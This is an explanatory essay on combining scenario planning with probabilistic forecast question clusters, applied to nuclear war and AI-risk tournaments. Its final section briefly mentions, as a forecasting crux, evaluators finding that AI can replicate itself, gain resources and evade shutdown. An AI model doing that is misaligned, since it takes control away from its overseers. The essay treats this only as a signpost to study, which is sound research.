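# Peter Scoblic's Foresight Framework Applied to Anticipating Advanced AI

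## How Scoblic and Tetlock join scenarios to forecasts

A scenario is a detailed account of one plausible future, written to test plans and assumptions rather than to predict. A probabilistic forecast is an estimate of the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a given date. People who practise one method have often distrusted the other. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 2020, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock argued that governments should combine them by writing several scenarios, then asking good forecasters precise short-term questions whose answers hint at which scenario the world is moving towards. They wrote for US national security officials and used China as their example. Advanced AI presents a similar difficulty, since decisions about it have consequences years ahead and there are few past cases from which to estimate probabilities.

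Scoblic, a former executive editor of *Foreign Policy* and *The New Republic*, took a doctorate at Harvard Business School and co-founded the consultancy Event Horizon Strategies. Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent decades measuring how well people predict political events. In Mechanical Dolphin's three-part blog interview *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic says he came to the subject through Tetlock's work. Tetlock had found ways to put probabilities on events that looked unpredictable, and Scoblic wanted to know what to do about the uncertainty that remained.

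### Scenarios as invented experience

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, calculation or past statistics show how likely each outcome is. An insurer pricing fire cover faces risk, because thousands of houses have burned before. Under uncertainty, events have too little precedent for past frequencies to support a probability. Scoblic argues in his doctoral dissertation, *Learning from the Future* (2020), that the defining feature of Knightian uncertainty is the absence of any analogous case.

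American planners of nuclear war had no past case to reason from. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force set up after the Second World War, first tried to solve the problem by calculation. Its model produced a plan to swamp Soviet air defences with a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers, which would carry no bombs because the country lacked the fissile material to arm them. The calculation did not account for the pilots' lives. Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, proposed instead that planners invent cases to reason from, which he called "ersatz experience".

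Pierre Wack, an executive at Royal Dutch Shell, encountered the technique in the 1970s at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had co-founded. According to Scoblic (2023), in *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable*, Wack used it on colleagues who assumed Shell would keep its access to Middle Eastern oil. One of Shell's scenarios anticipated the tripling of oil prices after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, judge that Shell's later scenarios had far deeper impact. Those scenarios were perhaps less farsighted, but senior leaders were more involved in developing them.

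The two-by-two became the standard way to write scenarios in business. Planners pick two driving forces that are important and uncertain, then combine opposite values of each to get four futures. *Managing Geopolitical Risks Through Strategic Foresight* (Scoblic, 2021) gives an example on Covid-19, adapted from Deloitte and Salesforce. Its axes are the severity of the pandemic and the degree of collaboration within and among countries. Low severity and high collaboration give "The Passing Storm", while high severity and low collaboration give "Lone Wolves", in which isolationist governments shorten supply chains and increase surveillance. In "Sunrise in the East", the pandemic is severe and East Asian countries lead a joint response. In "Good Company", large firms collaborate where governments fail to. Planners then work backwards from each future and ask what must have happened to produce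 it. Scoblic used the same procedure for the scenarios in his 2023 report, which concern nuclear dangers in 2043.

There is little evidence that this approach improves decisions. In his dissertation, Scoblic studied Project Evergreen, a scenario exercise that the US Coast Guard holds every four years, and concluded that it helped the service plan for the long term while acting in the present. But a qualitative study of one organisation cannot show how the Coast Guard would have fared without the exercise. Scoblic and Tetlock also report forecasters' complaint that the alleged benefits of scenario planning lack consistent support.

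### Forecasts and how to score them

Forecasting has a better record of measurement because forecasters limit themselves to questions with definite answers. Scoblic and Tetlock call the standard the "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, while "Will I fall in love?" does not. Forecasting platforms apply this standard through resolution criteria, the written rules that specify how a question is settled, by what date and from what source.

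A Brier score then measures the forecast's accuracy. If a forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance and it happens, the gap between forecast and outcome is 0.1, and the score is the square of that gap, 0.01. If the event does not happen, the gap is 0.9 and the score is 0.81. A forecaster's record is the average score over many questions, and lower is better. Some tournaments add the squared gap for the event's not happening, which doubles the score. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives 0.02 and 1.62 for the same forecast. Scoblic's 2021 slides say the best 2 per cent of forecasters averaged 0.25 in their first year, "significantly better than chance". That is right on the doubled scale, where answering 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5, but on the single scale those same answers would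 score 0.25.

A good score requires calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Tetlock's early research, published in 2005, found that experts were poorly calibrated, with events they called certain happening only 80 per cent of the time. *A Better Crystal Ball* adds that experts fared even worse against amateur news junkies. Tetlock's account in Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* is milder, describing educated amateurs as "not appreciably less accurate" than specialists. Someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains three days in ten, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. So Tetlock, on a panel reported in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), pairs calibration with resolution, which here means telling apart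 the events that will happen from those that will not.

Between 2011 and 2013, Tetlock's group tested whether people could learn to forecast better, in a tournament funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 geopolitical outcomes, and the researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and teamwork. About 45 minutes of probability training improved accuracy, and so did working in teams. Scenario training, which taught people to imagine more futures and map them as decision trees, also helped, though less than probability training. This is a small piece of direct evidence that imagination can improve accuracy.

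Selecting the best forecasters produced the largest gain. Mellers and colleagues put the 60 top performers of the first year, the "superforecasters", into separate teams. In the second year, on questions open for at least a month, their forecasts from the first week scored an average of 0.25 on the doubled scale, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week the scores were 0.07 and 0.26. Tetlock says in an *Edge* master class (2015) that in its first year the group passed IARPA's fourth-year target of a 50 per cent improvement on the simple average of the crowd. Scoblic and Tetlock write that the top performers scored 30 per cent better than CIA analysts with access to classified information.

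These results apply to short-term forecasts. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never for more than 418. Scoblic and Tetlock say that at three to five years, even the best forecasters become hard to distinguish from guessers.

### Question clusters

Scenarios and forecasts each fail where the other is strong. Scoblic and Tetlock write that scenarios offer "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasts offer "too narrow a glimpse". If China may rise, fall or do anything in between, an official has no idea what to prepare for. But even with a sound estimate of the chance of a fatal naval skirmish by December, the official still doesn't know how far China will threaten American interests in twenty years.

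Scenarios also mislead, because a good story feels likely. People may rate a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait as more probable than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) criticise policymakers on related grounds for "futurethink", the use of fictional scenarios to predict what AI and other new technologies will bring.

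Scoblic and Tetlock propose linking scenarios to forecasts through question clusters. A question cluster is a set of forecasting questions drawn from a scenario, which together show whether the world is moving towards it. Each question concerns a signpost, an observable event or measurement that makes one scenario more likely relative to others. Tetlock had suggested such clusters before. The 2020 article applies them to scenario planning and illustrates the method with four scenarios for China in 2050 that RAND had just published.

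Scoblic and Tetlock start with the choice of uncertainties, placing RAND's futures roughly on a two-by-two grid with the strength of China's political leadership on one axis and the strength of its economy on the other. They then turn to the four scenarios: "Triumphant China" leads the world in most domains, "Ascendant China" is the preeminent power in Asia and some other regions, "Stagnant China" suffers low growth and social unrest, and "Imploding China" faces a crisis that threatens its existence.

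The analysts then draw a cluster of questions from each scenario. For "Triumphant China", the article offers three: whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, on 31 December 2020; whether China's GDP growth would exceed ten per cent in 2023; and when its state television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America.

Forecasters put probabilities on the questions in a cluster and revise them as news comes in. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent on the island question would be immediately useful to the US Navy but should not settle whether China will triumph. Scoblic and Tetlock say that if all the forecasts in the cluster move the same way, Washington may want to adjust its strategy. As the outcomes become known, analysts rewrite the scenarios and draw up new clusters of questions.

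The examples are rougher than the method requires. Ten per cent growth in 2023 would have been a strong sign that China would dominate the world in 2050, but its absence is little evidence against that outcome, since China could dominate without it. The television question doesn't specify a source for audience figures, so two honest judges could resolve it differently.

Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements before an attack. A cluster improves on these lists because its questions have fixed meanings and its forecasts can change before the event occurs. Scoblic puts most weight on evidence against a favoured future. In KPMG's *Getting better at seeing ahead*, an interview for company directors, he says that people come to assume a story about the future is true and then see signs of it everywhere. With a cluster, they have to write down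 beforehand what would count against the story.

### Scenarios that overlap

Scoblic and Tetlock say that decision-makers need to know which future is most likely, and the abstract of the article's 2021 reprint refers to probabilistic judgments about "the likelihood of different scenarios". Taken literally, this is something scenarios cannot provide. Scoblic's 2023 report states that they "are not meant to be exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and the probabilities of a set of futures are only certain to add up to 100 per cent if exactly one of them must come true. China in 2050 might combine the modern military of one RAND scenario with the social unrest of another, or resemble none of the four. Detail adds to the problem, because the probability that everything in a scenario several pages long will happen is close to zero, and this is true of every such scenario in the set.

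Comparison survives this objection. For two scenarios A and B and a signpost E, the rules of probability give:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The fraction in square brackets after the equals sign measures how much more likely E is in one world than in the other. If E is equally likely in both, it doesn't change their relative probability, however dramatic the event. If E is more likely under A, then A becomes more probable relative to B. The comparison involves only A and B, so it holds even when they overlap and when other futures exist, but it doesn't show how probable A is overall. A can become more probable relative to B while both become less probable relative to a future that nobody wrote down.

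In an early trial of this approach, *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) built a simplified version of Tetlock's clusters at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. They wrote three scenarios for technology and security in 2025 and asked a crowd, mostly graduate students, to forecast measurable trends relevant to those scenarios. They took the gap between the crowd's forecast and a projection from past data, and divided it by the width of the projection's confidence interval. For US-China trade in 2021, the gap was $142 billion and the interval was $156 billion wide, which gives 0.9. They averaged such figures to get one number for each trend.

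| Trend | Crowd's departure from past trend | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | +0.6 | rising | falling | rising |
| Defense Department AI research | +0.2 | rising | falling | rising |
| Commercial AI research | +0.2 | falling | rising | rising |
| Skilled-labour migration | −0.3 | falling | rising | no signal |
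| Remote tech work | +5.2 | stable or falling | rising | no signal |

The top two rows count against "Virtually Integrated". The other two scenarios have the same expected results in those rows, but commercial research can distinguish between them. Page and colleagues left out a fourth scenario, in which tensions fall and the AI industry declines, because experts thought it unlikely. If the forecasts had pointed to that scenario, no column would have matched them, which would have been a useful warning.

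The last row shows by far the largest departure, and it supports "Virtually Integrated", yet Page and colleagues read the table as a close contest between the other two scenarios. The likely explanation is that the pandemic brought remote work without the rest of that scenario. *A Better Crystal Ball* allows for this when it says that clusters may reveal which "elements" of which futures are emerging, a safer claim than predicting which future will occur. Page and colleagues also declined to compute a single figure for each scenario because they thought more arithmetic would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of measures.

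Analysts can assign true probabilities to the four cells of a two-by-two matrix by giving each axis a measurable threshold and a date, so that the cells exclude one another and cover every case. The probabilities don't apply to the stories inside the cells, which remain illustrations.

The fraction P(E | A) / P(E | B) poses a harder problem. Its numerator and denominator are both conditional forecasts, each giving the probability of one event assuming another has happened. Tournaments can score a forecast of Chinese growth in 2023, but until 2050 nobody can score a judgment of how much we can infer about 2050 from that growth. The link from signpost to scenario therefore rests on the kind of expert opinion that Tetlock's early research found unreliable.

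### How clusters go wrong

In the Mechanical Dolphin interview, Scoblic is asked about keeping the hybrid method to a gold standard, and he begins his reply with the danger of self-deception. People may do the work badly and believe they have done it well, like a forecaster who understands calibration but has never checked their own. Loosely framed questions add to the danger because the participants have not agreed on what counts as a significant change.

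Correlated questions are harder to notice. The reply warns against "looking for the same thing in two different places", and the Georgetown trial illustrates how easily this happens. Two of its four measures of US-China tension were trade and visas for Chinese workers. A pandemic can reduce both without any change in relations, and an analyst who counts them separately will think the evidence of rising tension is twice as strong as it is.

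Analysts may also be watching the wrong thing. The interview and the article both cite a study of nearly two million US diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at telling which events of their own time would matter later. A varied cluster of questions limits the damage from any one poor signpost, but it doesn't help if the development that matters is missing from every scenario, because the questions come from the scenarios.

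Later users have tried to choose forecast questions more rigorously. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) credits Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal and breaks a strategic issue into drivers, then signals, then forecast questions. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint product of RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, keeps only the questions whose answers would be most informative and has analysts revisit the scenarios when an answer contradicts a key assumption. One of its sample question maps concerns how the AI landscape will change now that AI agents have shipped as desktop products.

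## Scoblic's own forecasts, scenarios and statements on AI

Forecasters of nuclear war, like forecasters of advanced AI, lack a base rate, the frequency of similar past events from which a forecast normally starts. Scoblic has applied both halves of his method, scenarios and forecasts, to nuclear war in separate projects. In a podcast, The Briefing's *Peter Scoblic* (2022), he extends Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty into a continuum that ends in ignorance, where people cannot imagine all the possible futures. He takes the category of ignorance from the Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser. In his 2021 slides, Scoblic says that scenarios move people out of ignorance and forecasts move them from uncertainty towards risk.

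### A forecast of nuclear war

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a team of forecasters called Samotsvety estimated the chance that a nuclear strike would kill a resident of London in the coming month. They multiplied the probabilities of four steps: NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire, a weapon hits London, well-informed people fail to leave in time, and the explosion kills those who stay. The result was about 24 in a million, and the team advised against evacuating big cities.

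Scoblic (2022) replied on 26 March on the same website, the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*. Josh Rosenberg, who worked with Tetlock's research team, edited the comment and presented it as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents try to identify exactly where they disagree. His preface also announced a tournament for experts and forecasters, probably the one described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

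Scoblic objected first to where the chain began. A nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia has no precedent, so forecasting it is as hard as forecasting a strike on London. He put an earlier event in front of it, a conventional war between NATO and Russia that kills at least 100 troops within a year, and gave that 5 per cent. He then made a conditional forecast of 25 per cent for nuclear war if such a conventional war breaks out:

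0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, or 1.25 per cent a year

Samotsvety's figure for a nuclear exchange was 0.8 per cent a year.

Conventional war between NATO and Russia has never happened either, but the two sides have often come close to direct conflict and held back. In 2018 American troops fought Russian mercenaries in Syria without escalation. Such cases are imperfect, but a forecaster can reason from them. Scoblic thought it 95 per cent likely that conventional fighting would come before any nuclear exchange. People would see that fighting begin, so worried Londoners would have a chance to leave.

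That makes conventional war a signpost, and his figures imply a strong one, although he did not do this calculation himself. If 95 per cent of the risk of a nuclear exchange comes through conventional war, the total risk is about 1.3 per cent a year. The chance of conventional war is then 95 per cent in a year with a nuclear exchange and about 3.8 per cent in a year without one, so its outbreak would multiply the odds of a nuclear exchange by 25. In a year without conventional war, the nuclear risk would be about 0.07 per cent.

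A commenter on the forum pointed out, however, that a false alarm could start a nuclear war with no fighting beforehand. In one incident, a weather rocket had a flight path like that of an American submarine missile, and President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. If he had launched, a Londoner waiting for conventional war would have had no warning.

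The inputs are also rough estimates. Scoblic thought one could argue for any figure below 10 per cent for conventional war, and he took the midpoint. His 25 per cent figure combines his own judgment with an informal survey of nuclear experts, whose answers varied widely. He also quotes the nuclear scholar James Acton, a self-described believer in probabilistic forecasting, who says he cannot estimate the chance of nuclear use even to within an order of magnitude.

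The two chains compare as follows:

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Scoblic's figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within a year | 0.8% | 1.25% | 1.6 |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, informed people fail to escape beforehand | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Share of those remaining who die | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Death from staying in London for the next month | 0.00241% | 0.037% | 15 |

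Scoblic and Samotsvety disagree least about the nuclear exchange, the step Scoblic rebuilt, and most about London. Samotsvety's estimate of 18 per cent implies that London would probably not be hit even after NATO and Russia had fired nuclear weapons at each other. Scoblic called this a highly confident answer to whether anyone can control escalation once it starts, which strategists have debated since the early Cold War. Russian doctrine calls for strikes on "administrative and political centers", and London is one. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2018 that its annual exercise always ends in global nuclear war. Scoblic thought even odds would be reasonable given the disagreement, but his own estimate was higher.

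The agreement on 78 per cent followed a misunderstanding. Scoblic at first took the question to mean a single "tactical" weapon, which he would expect to kill about 8 per cent of people in central London straight away. Samotsvety's members explained that they meant a range of attacks, including much larger weapons. The wording alone had made a tenfold difference, which careful resolution criteria would have prevented.

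### Samotsvety's reply

Two members of Samotsvety replied below the post. They thought Scoblic knew the states and their weapons well but was weaker at turning that knowledge into probabilities. They were thinking of readers who would leave London at early signs of trouble, while he was thinking of people leaving after nuclear war had begun. He accepted that people who left early would have better odds, but wondered how many would go and stay away for months.

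They also objected to a figure that both sides had used, a peacetime risk of 0.38 per cent a year. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez had calculated it as the simple average of many estimates, and high estimates dominate such an average. The simple average of 0.01 and 1 per cent is about 0.5 per cent, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1 per cent. Samotsvety's members took the geometric mean of the odds in Rodriguez's data and got 0.13 per cent. Scoblic conceded the point and said it would lower his estimate a little. But the correction applies to his peacetime baseline, which is not used in the calculation that multiplies 5 per cent by 25 per cent. He had raised that baseline from 0.38 to 0.65 per cent because arms control between the United States and Russia had decayed.

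Escape and averaging explain only part of the order-of-magnitude difference between the two forecasts, though the Samotsvety members concluded that together they explained it. If Scoblic adopted Samotsvety's figures for escape and for a nuclear exchange, his result would still be 3.6 times theirs because he considers London more likely to be hit in such an exchange. The remaining difference is a dispute about nuclear strategy, which no rule for averaging forecasts can resolve.

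They also disagreed about Knightian uncertainty. Scoblic had warned that nuclear war is close to a pure case of it and that forecasts of it deserve more humility than most. Samotsvety's members replied that one could start from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability even to something that has never happened. After *n* years without an event, the estimated chance of it happening in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). They did not do the calculation, but 77 years without a nuclear war gives about 1.3 per cent, very close to Scoblic's figure. Scoblic was open to such models but asked whether anyone had validated them on rare events.

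A similar problem arose over London. Samotsvety's members argued that a forecaster who knew nothing should divide the probability equally among the possible outcomes. They listed four, which would get 25 per cent each: a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation to places such as London. Scoblic answered that one could just as well list containment on one battlefield, containment in one region of Ukraine and so on, until escalation had a tiny share. His objection is a good one because the 25 per cent depends on how someone chose to write the list. AI forecasters who begin from a list of possible outcomes face the same difficulty.

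NATO and Russia did not go to war in the following year, so the Brier score for the annual nuclear question is 0.00016 for Scoblic and 0.00006 for Samotsvety, a negligible difference. It would take more than a thousand years of outcomes to show with any confidence whether Scoblic's 1.25 per cent or Samotsvety's 0.8 per cent was closer to the truth.

Scoblic also criticized the Samotsvety team for expressing the danger of nuclear war in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) and hours of lost productivity, which he said "trivializes the apocalypse". An official who sees a monthly risk of 0.067 per cent may conclude that nuclear war needs no attention. He argued that people have to imagine nuclear war as well as calculate its probability.

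### Nuclear dangers in 2043

Scoblic wanted his 2023 report to loosen the assumptions of American nuclear experts, who he thought were repeating Cold War arguments with more confidence than the evidence allowed. He surveyed 100 of them about current and future dangers, and 50 replied. Of those, 78 per cent named Russia among their top three current concerns, but only 24 per cent expected it to be a top danger in 2043. Few mentioned nuclear terrorism, although security experts polled in 2005 had put the chance of a nuclear attack by 2015 at 29 per cent.

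Twenty of the respondents then joined a one-day online workshop. Scoblic used their suggestions and the survey to choose two axes, political polarisation in the United States and international cooperation on climate change. Half the survey's respondents had named American political dysfunction as a major influence on future nuclear dangers, making it the most common answer. Four teams of five each took one combination of the two axes and sketched a world that fit it and a path to that world. Scoblic expanded the sketches into full stories, which the participants could correct.

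Afterwards the participants gave the exercise a median rating of 4 out of 5 for usefulness, but few reported changing their opinions about future nuclear dangers. One who reported little change also wrote, "We considered ideas I had never brought to mind." Scoblic takes such answers as a sign of subtler effects. He may be right, but the evidence is weak because the participants had all volunteered and nobody tested whether their later judgments improved.

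AI matters most in the scenario "The Fog of Life", where the United States cooperates on climate change but remains bitterly divided at home. Advances in AI and deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings) leave Americans and their politicians unable to agree on what is true, and arms control suffers. In 2042 Indian and Pakistani troops clash in Kashmir, and a video circulates that appears to show Indian soldiers desecrating Pakistani corpses. Extremists made it with generative AI, but by the time this comes out the two countries are on the brink of a nuclear exchange. At the end, outrage and fear among Pakistan's leaders make the use of tactical nuclear weapons "almost inevitable".

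AI is used here only for forgery. The plot requires nothing more capable than the video generators of the mid-2020s, and no AI system makes a military decision or escapes anyone's control. AI was not one of the axes or one of the five themes that Scoblic drew from the scenarios. A forged video could set off the same crisis in any of the four worlds, so the grid does not help judge what would make such a crisis more or less likely.

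Scoblic attached no forecasting questions to the scenarios, although the stories contain events that could have served as signposts. Donald Trump wins the 2024 election in both of the polarised worlds and loses or does not run in the other two. His victory therefore favoured the polarised worlds but did not help distinguish between them. In "Scarce-Water Reaction" he then leaves the Paris climate agreement again, while in "The Fog of Life" the United States meets its Paris targets by 2030. Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, which counts towards the first story and against the second. The withdrawal has no bearing on deepfakes, so a question cluster would need to cover them separately, for example by asking whether India or Pakistan will officially blame a border clash on a fabricated video before 2030.

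### Work on AI

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, later gave Scoblic a fellowship to support its work on nuclear risk, focusing on how AI could affect decisions during a nuclear crisis. NTI planned the fellowship for one year from 6 January 2025, but its profile page, *Peter Scoblic*, gives March 2026 as the end date. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) had already published forecasts on AI in nuclear command systems in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, but Scoblic is not a listed author.

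He has also been director of strategic foresight at Metaculus. *Peter Scoblic* (2024), a profile by the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, gives his title there as director of nuclear risk. He was chief strategy officer at FutureSearch, an AI startup that former Metaculus staff helped found. Some of the company's research could reduce the work of producing question clusters. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), which Scoblic also did not co-author, describes a system that automatically writes and resolves varied forecasting questions, a task that usually takes people a lot of time.

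Scoblic is writing a book for Simon & Schuster about attempts to quantify decision-making and efforts to preserve a role for human judgment. According to NTI, it covers subjects from early efforts to optimise strategy to recent advances in AI. He does not appear to have published a predicted date for the arrival of advanced AI or a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Scoblic's most direct statement about AI, in a 2021 interview with the KPMG Board Leadership Center, concerns its use in prediction. He saw "great potential" in using AI to pick up weak signals, such as the first cases of a disease outbreak, before people notice them, and he expected people and AI to work well together. But he warned against believing that AI's predictions are enough, because "the feedstock for these things is data from the past". In his view, nothing will ever replace the imagination that goes into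 scenario planning. He added that such hopes come in waves, as a new kind of data or analysis appears, people think they can finally see the future, and then something surprises them.

The point about past data proves less than he suggests. Human forecasters and scenario writers also learn from the past, so that point alone cannot show that people will always imagine futures better than machines.

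AI has become much better at forecasting since he spoke. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by May 2026 general-purpose models were approaching the combined forecast of Metaculus users but were still well behind its professional forecasters. Systems built specially for forecasting, such as FutureSearch's, had an advantage equal to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. *AI forecasting in 2026* urges caution about stronger claims that AI has matched superforecasters, since many rest on questions whose answers were already known and could have leaked into the test. All these comparisons involve precise questions with definite answers. Testing Scoblic's claim about imagination would instead require comparing scenarios written by AI and by people to see which better prepared their readers for what happened.

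## AI forecasting tournaments and question platforms

Enough AI forecasts have now resolved to show how well people predict AI a few years ahead. The largest scored set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded. The institute has also looked for near-term questions whose answers would be evidence about the long-term danger. A question cluster is only useful if such questions exist.

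### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject-matter experts forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of deliberation, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

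After four months, the two groups still disagreed about AI. The organisers defined human extinction as a world population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause this by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

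| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four results probably have one main cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, so it is fairer to treat them as one big surprise, to which the experts had given between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but this assumes that the results are independent and repeats the double counting that Scoblic warned about.

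The AI experts may also have been lucky that their field progressed quickly. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The climate experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and further from the truth, about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but it happened only in AI.

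Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the extended trend. This is a problem for reading a cluster as Page and colleagues did in their Georgetown trial, where they treated the crowd's departure from past trends as the signal. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions favored the algorithms, since many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

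The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so the institute could not use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, as it had hoped to do. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks therefore does little to support their estimate of 3 per cent.

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. The question depends on his opinion presumably because it is so hard to write a test that everyone would accept.

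### Questions that would change people's minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

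The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, though many participants attributed their changes to events outside the project. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

The participants also proposed "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their estimates. A crux is a signpost for a single outcome, where Scoblic and Tetlock's signposts help to choose among several scenarios. The researchers ranked the cruxes by value of information (VOI), which is how far a person expects the answer to move their estimate. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in the question:

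VOI = P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probability *p* is from the old one *q*. Participants supplied P(U), P(C) and P(U | C). The researchers could work out P(U | not C) from these, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to P(U). They then divided each VOI by the highest value possible for that person, which is the VOI of a question that would settle U outright.

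Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of the catastrophe at 20 per cent, but would raise it to 28 per cent if AI showed by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. They think this is 35 per cent likely. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate to 15.7 per cent if it doesn't happen. The question's value of information (VOI) is 2.1 per cent of the maximum, about the same as for the concerned group's best questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data include a sceptic who put catastrophe at 3 per cent whether or not a set of AI-assisted cyberattacks took place, so that question had a VOI of zero for them.

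For comparison, Scoblic's figures for nuclear war imply that learning whether NATO and Russia will fight a conventional war within the year scores about 52 per cent of the maximum for a nuclear exchange in that year. Scoblic never did this calculation himself. Conventional war is a late step on the path to a nuclear exchange, whereas the AI questions had to resolve by 2030 and inform an estimate for 2100.

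The table gives median answers for six of the cruxes. "Risk" is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
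| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

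The question in the first row, about what METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude, did most to narrow the disagreement. The pair of opponents in the middle of the ranking gave estimates 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen that gap to about 30 points, because the concerned member would become much more worried and the sceptic barely more. A no, meaning that the warning sign never appeared, would narrow it to about 19. On balance, the Forecasting Research Institute expects the answer to close about 5 per cent of the gap.

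Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. That is reasonable, since respected colleagues who changed their minds would presumably have seen new evidence. But the question is a poor signpost for officials because it doesn't specify what evidence to look for.

Some of the most discussed topics scored zero. The median person in each group would not change their estimate on learning that the US economy had grown by 4 per cent a year, or that the government had begun requiring AI systems to be tested before release.

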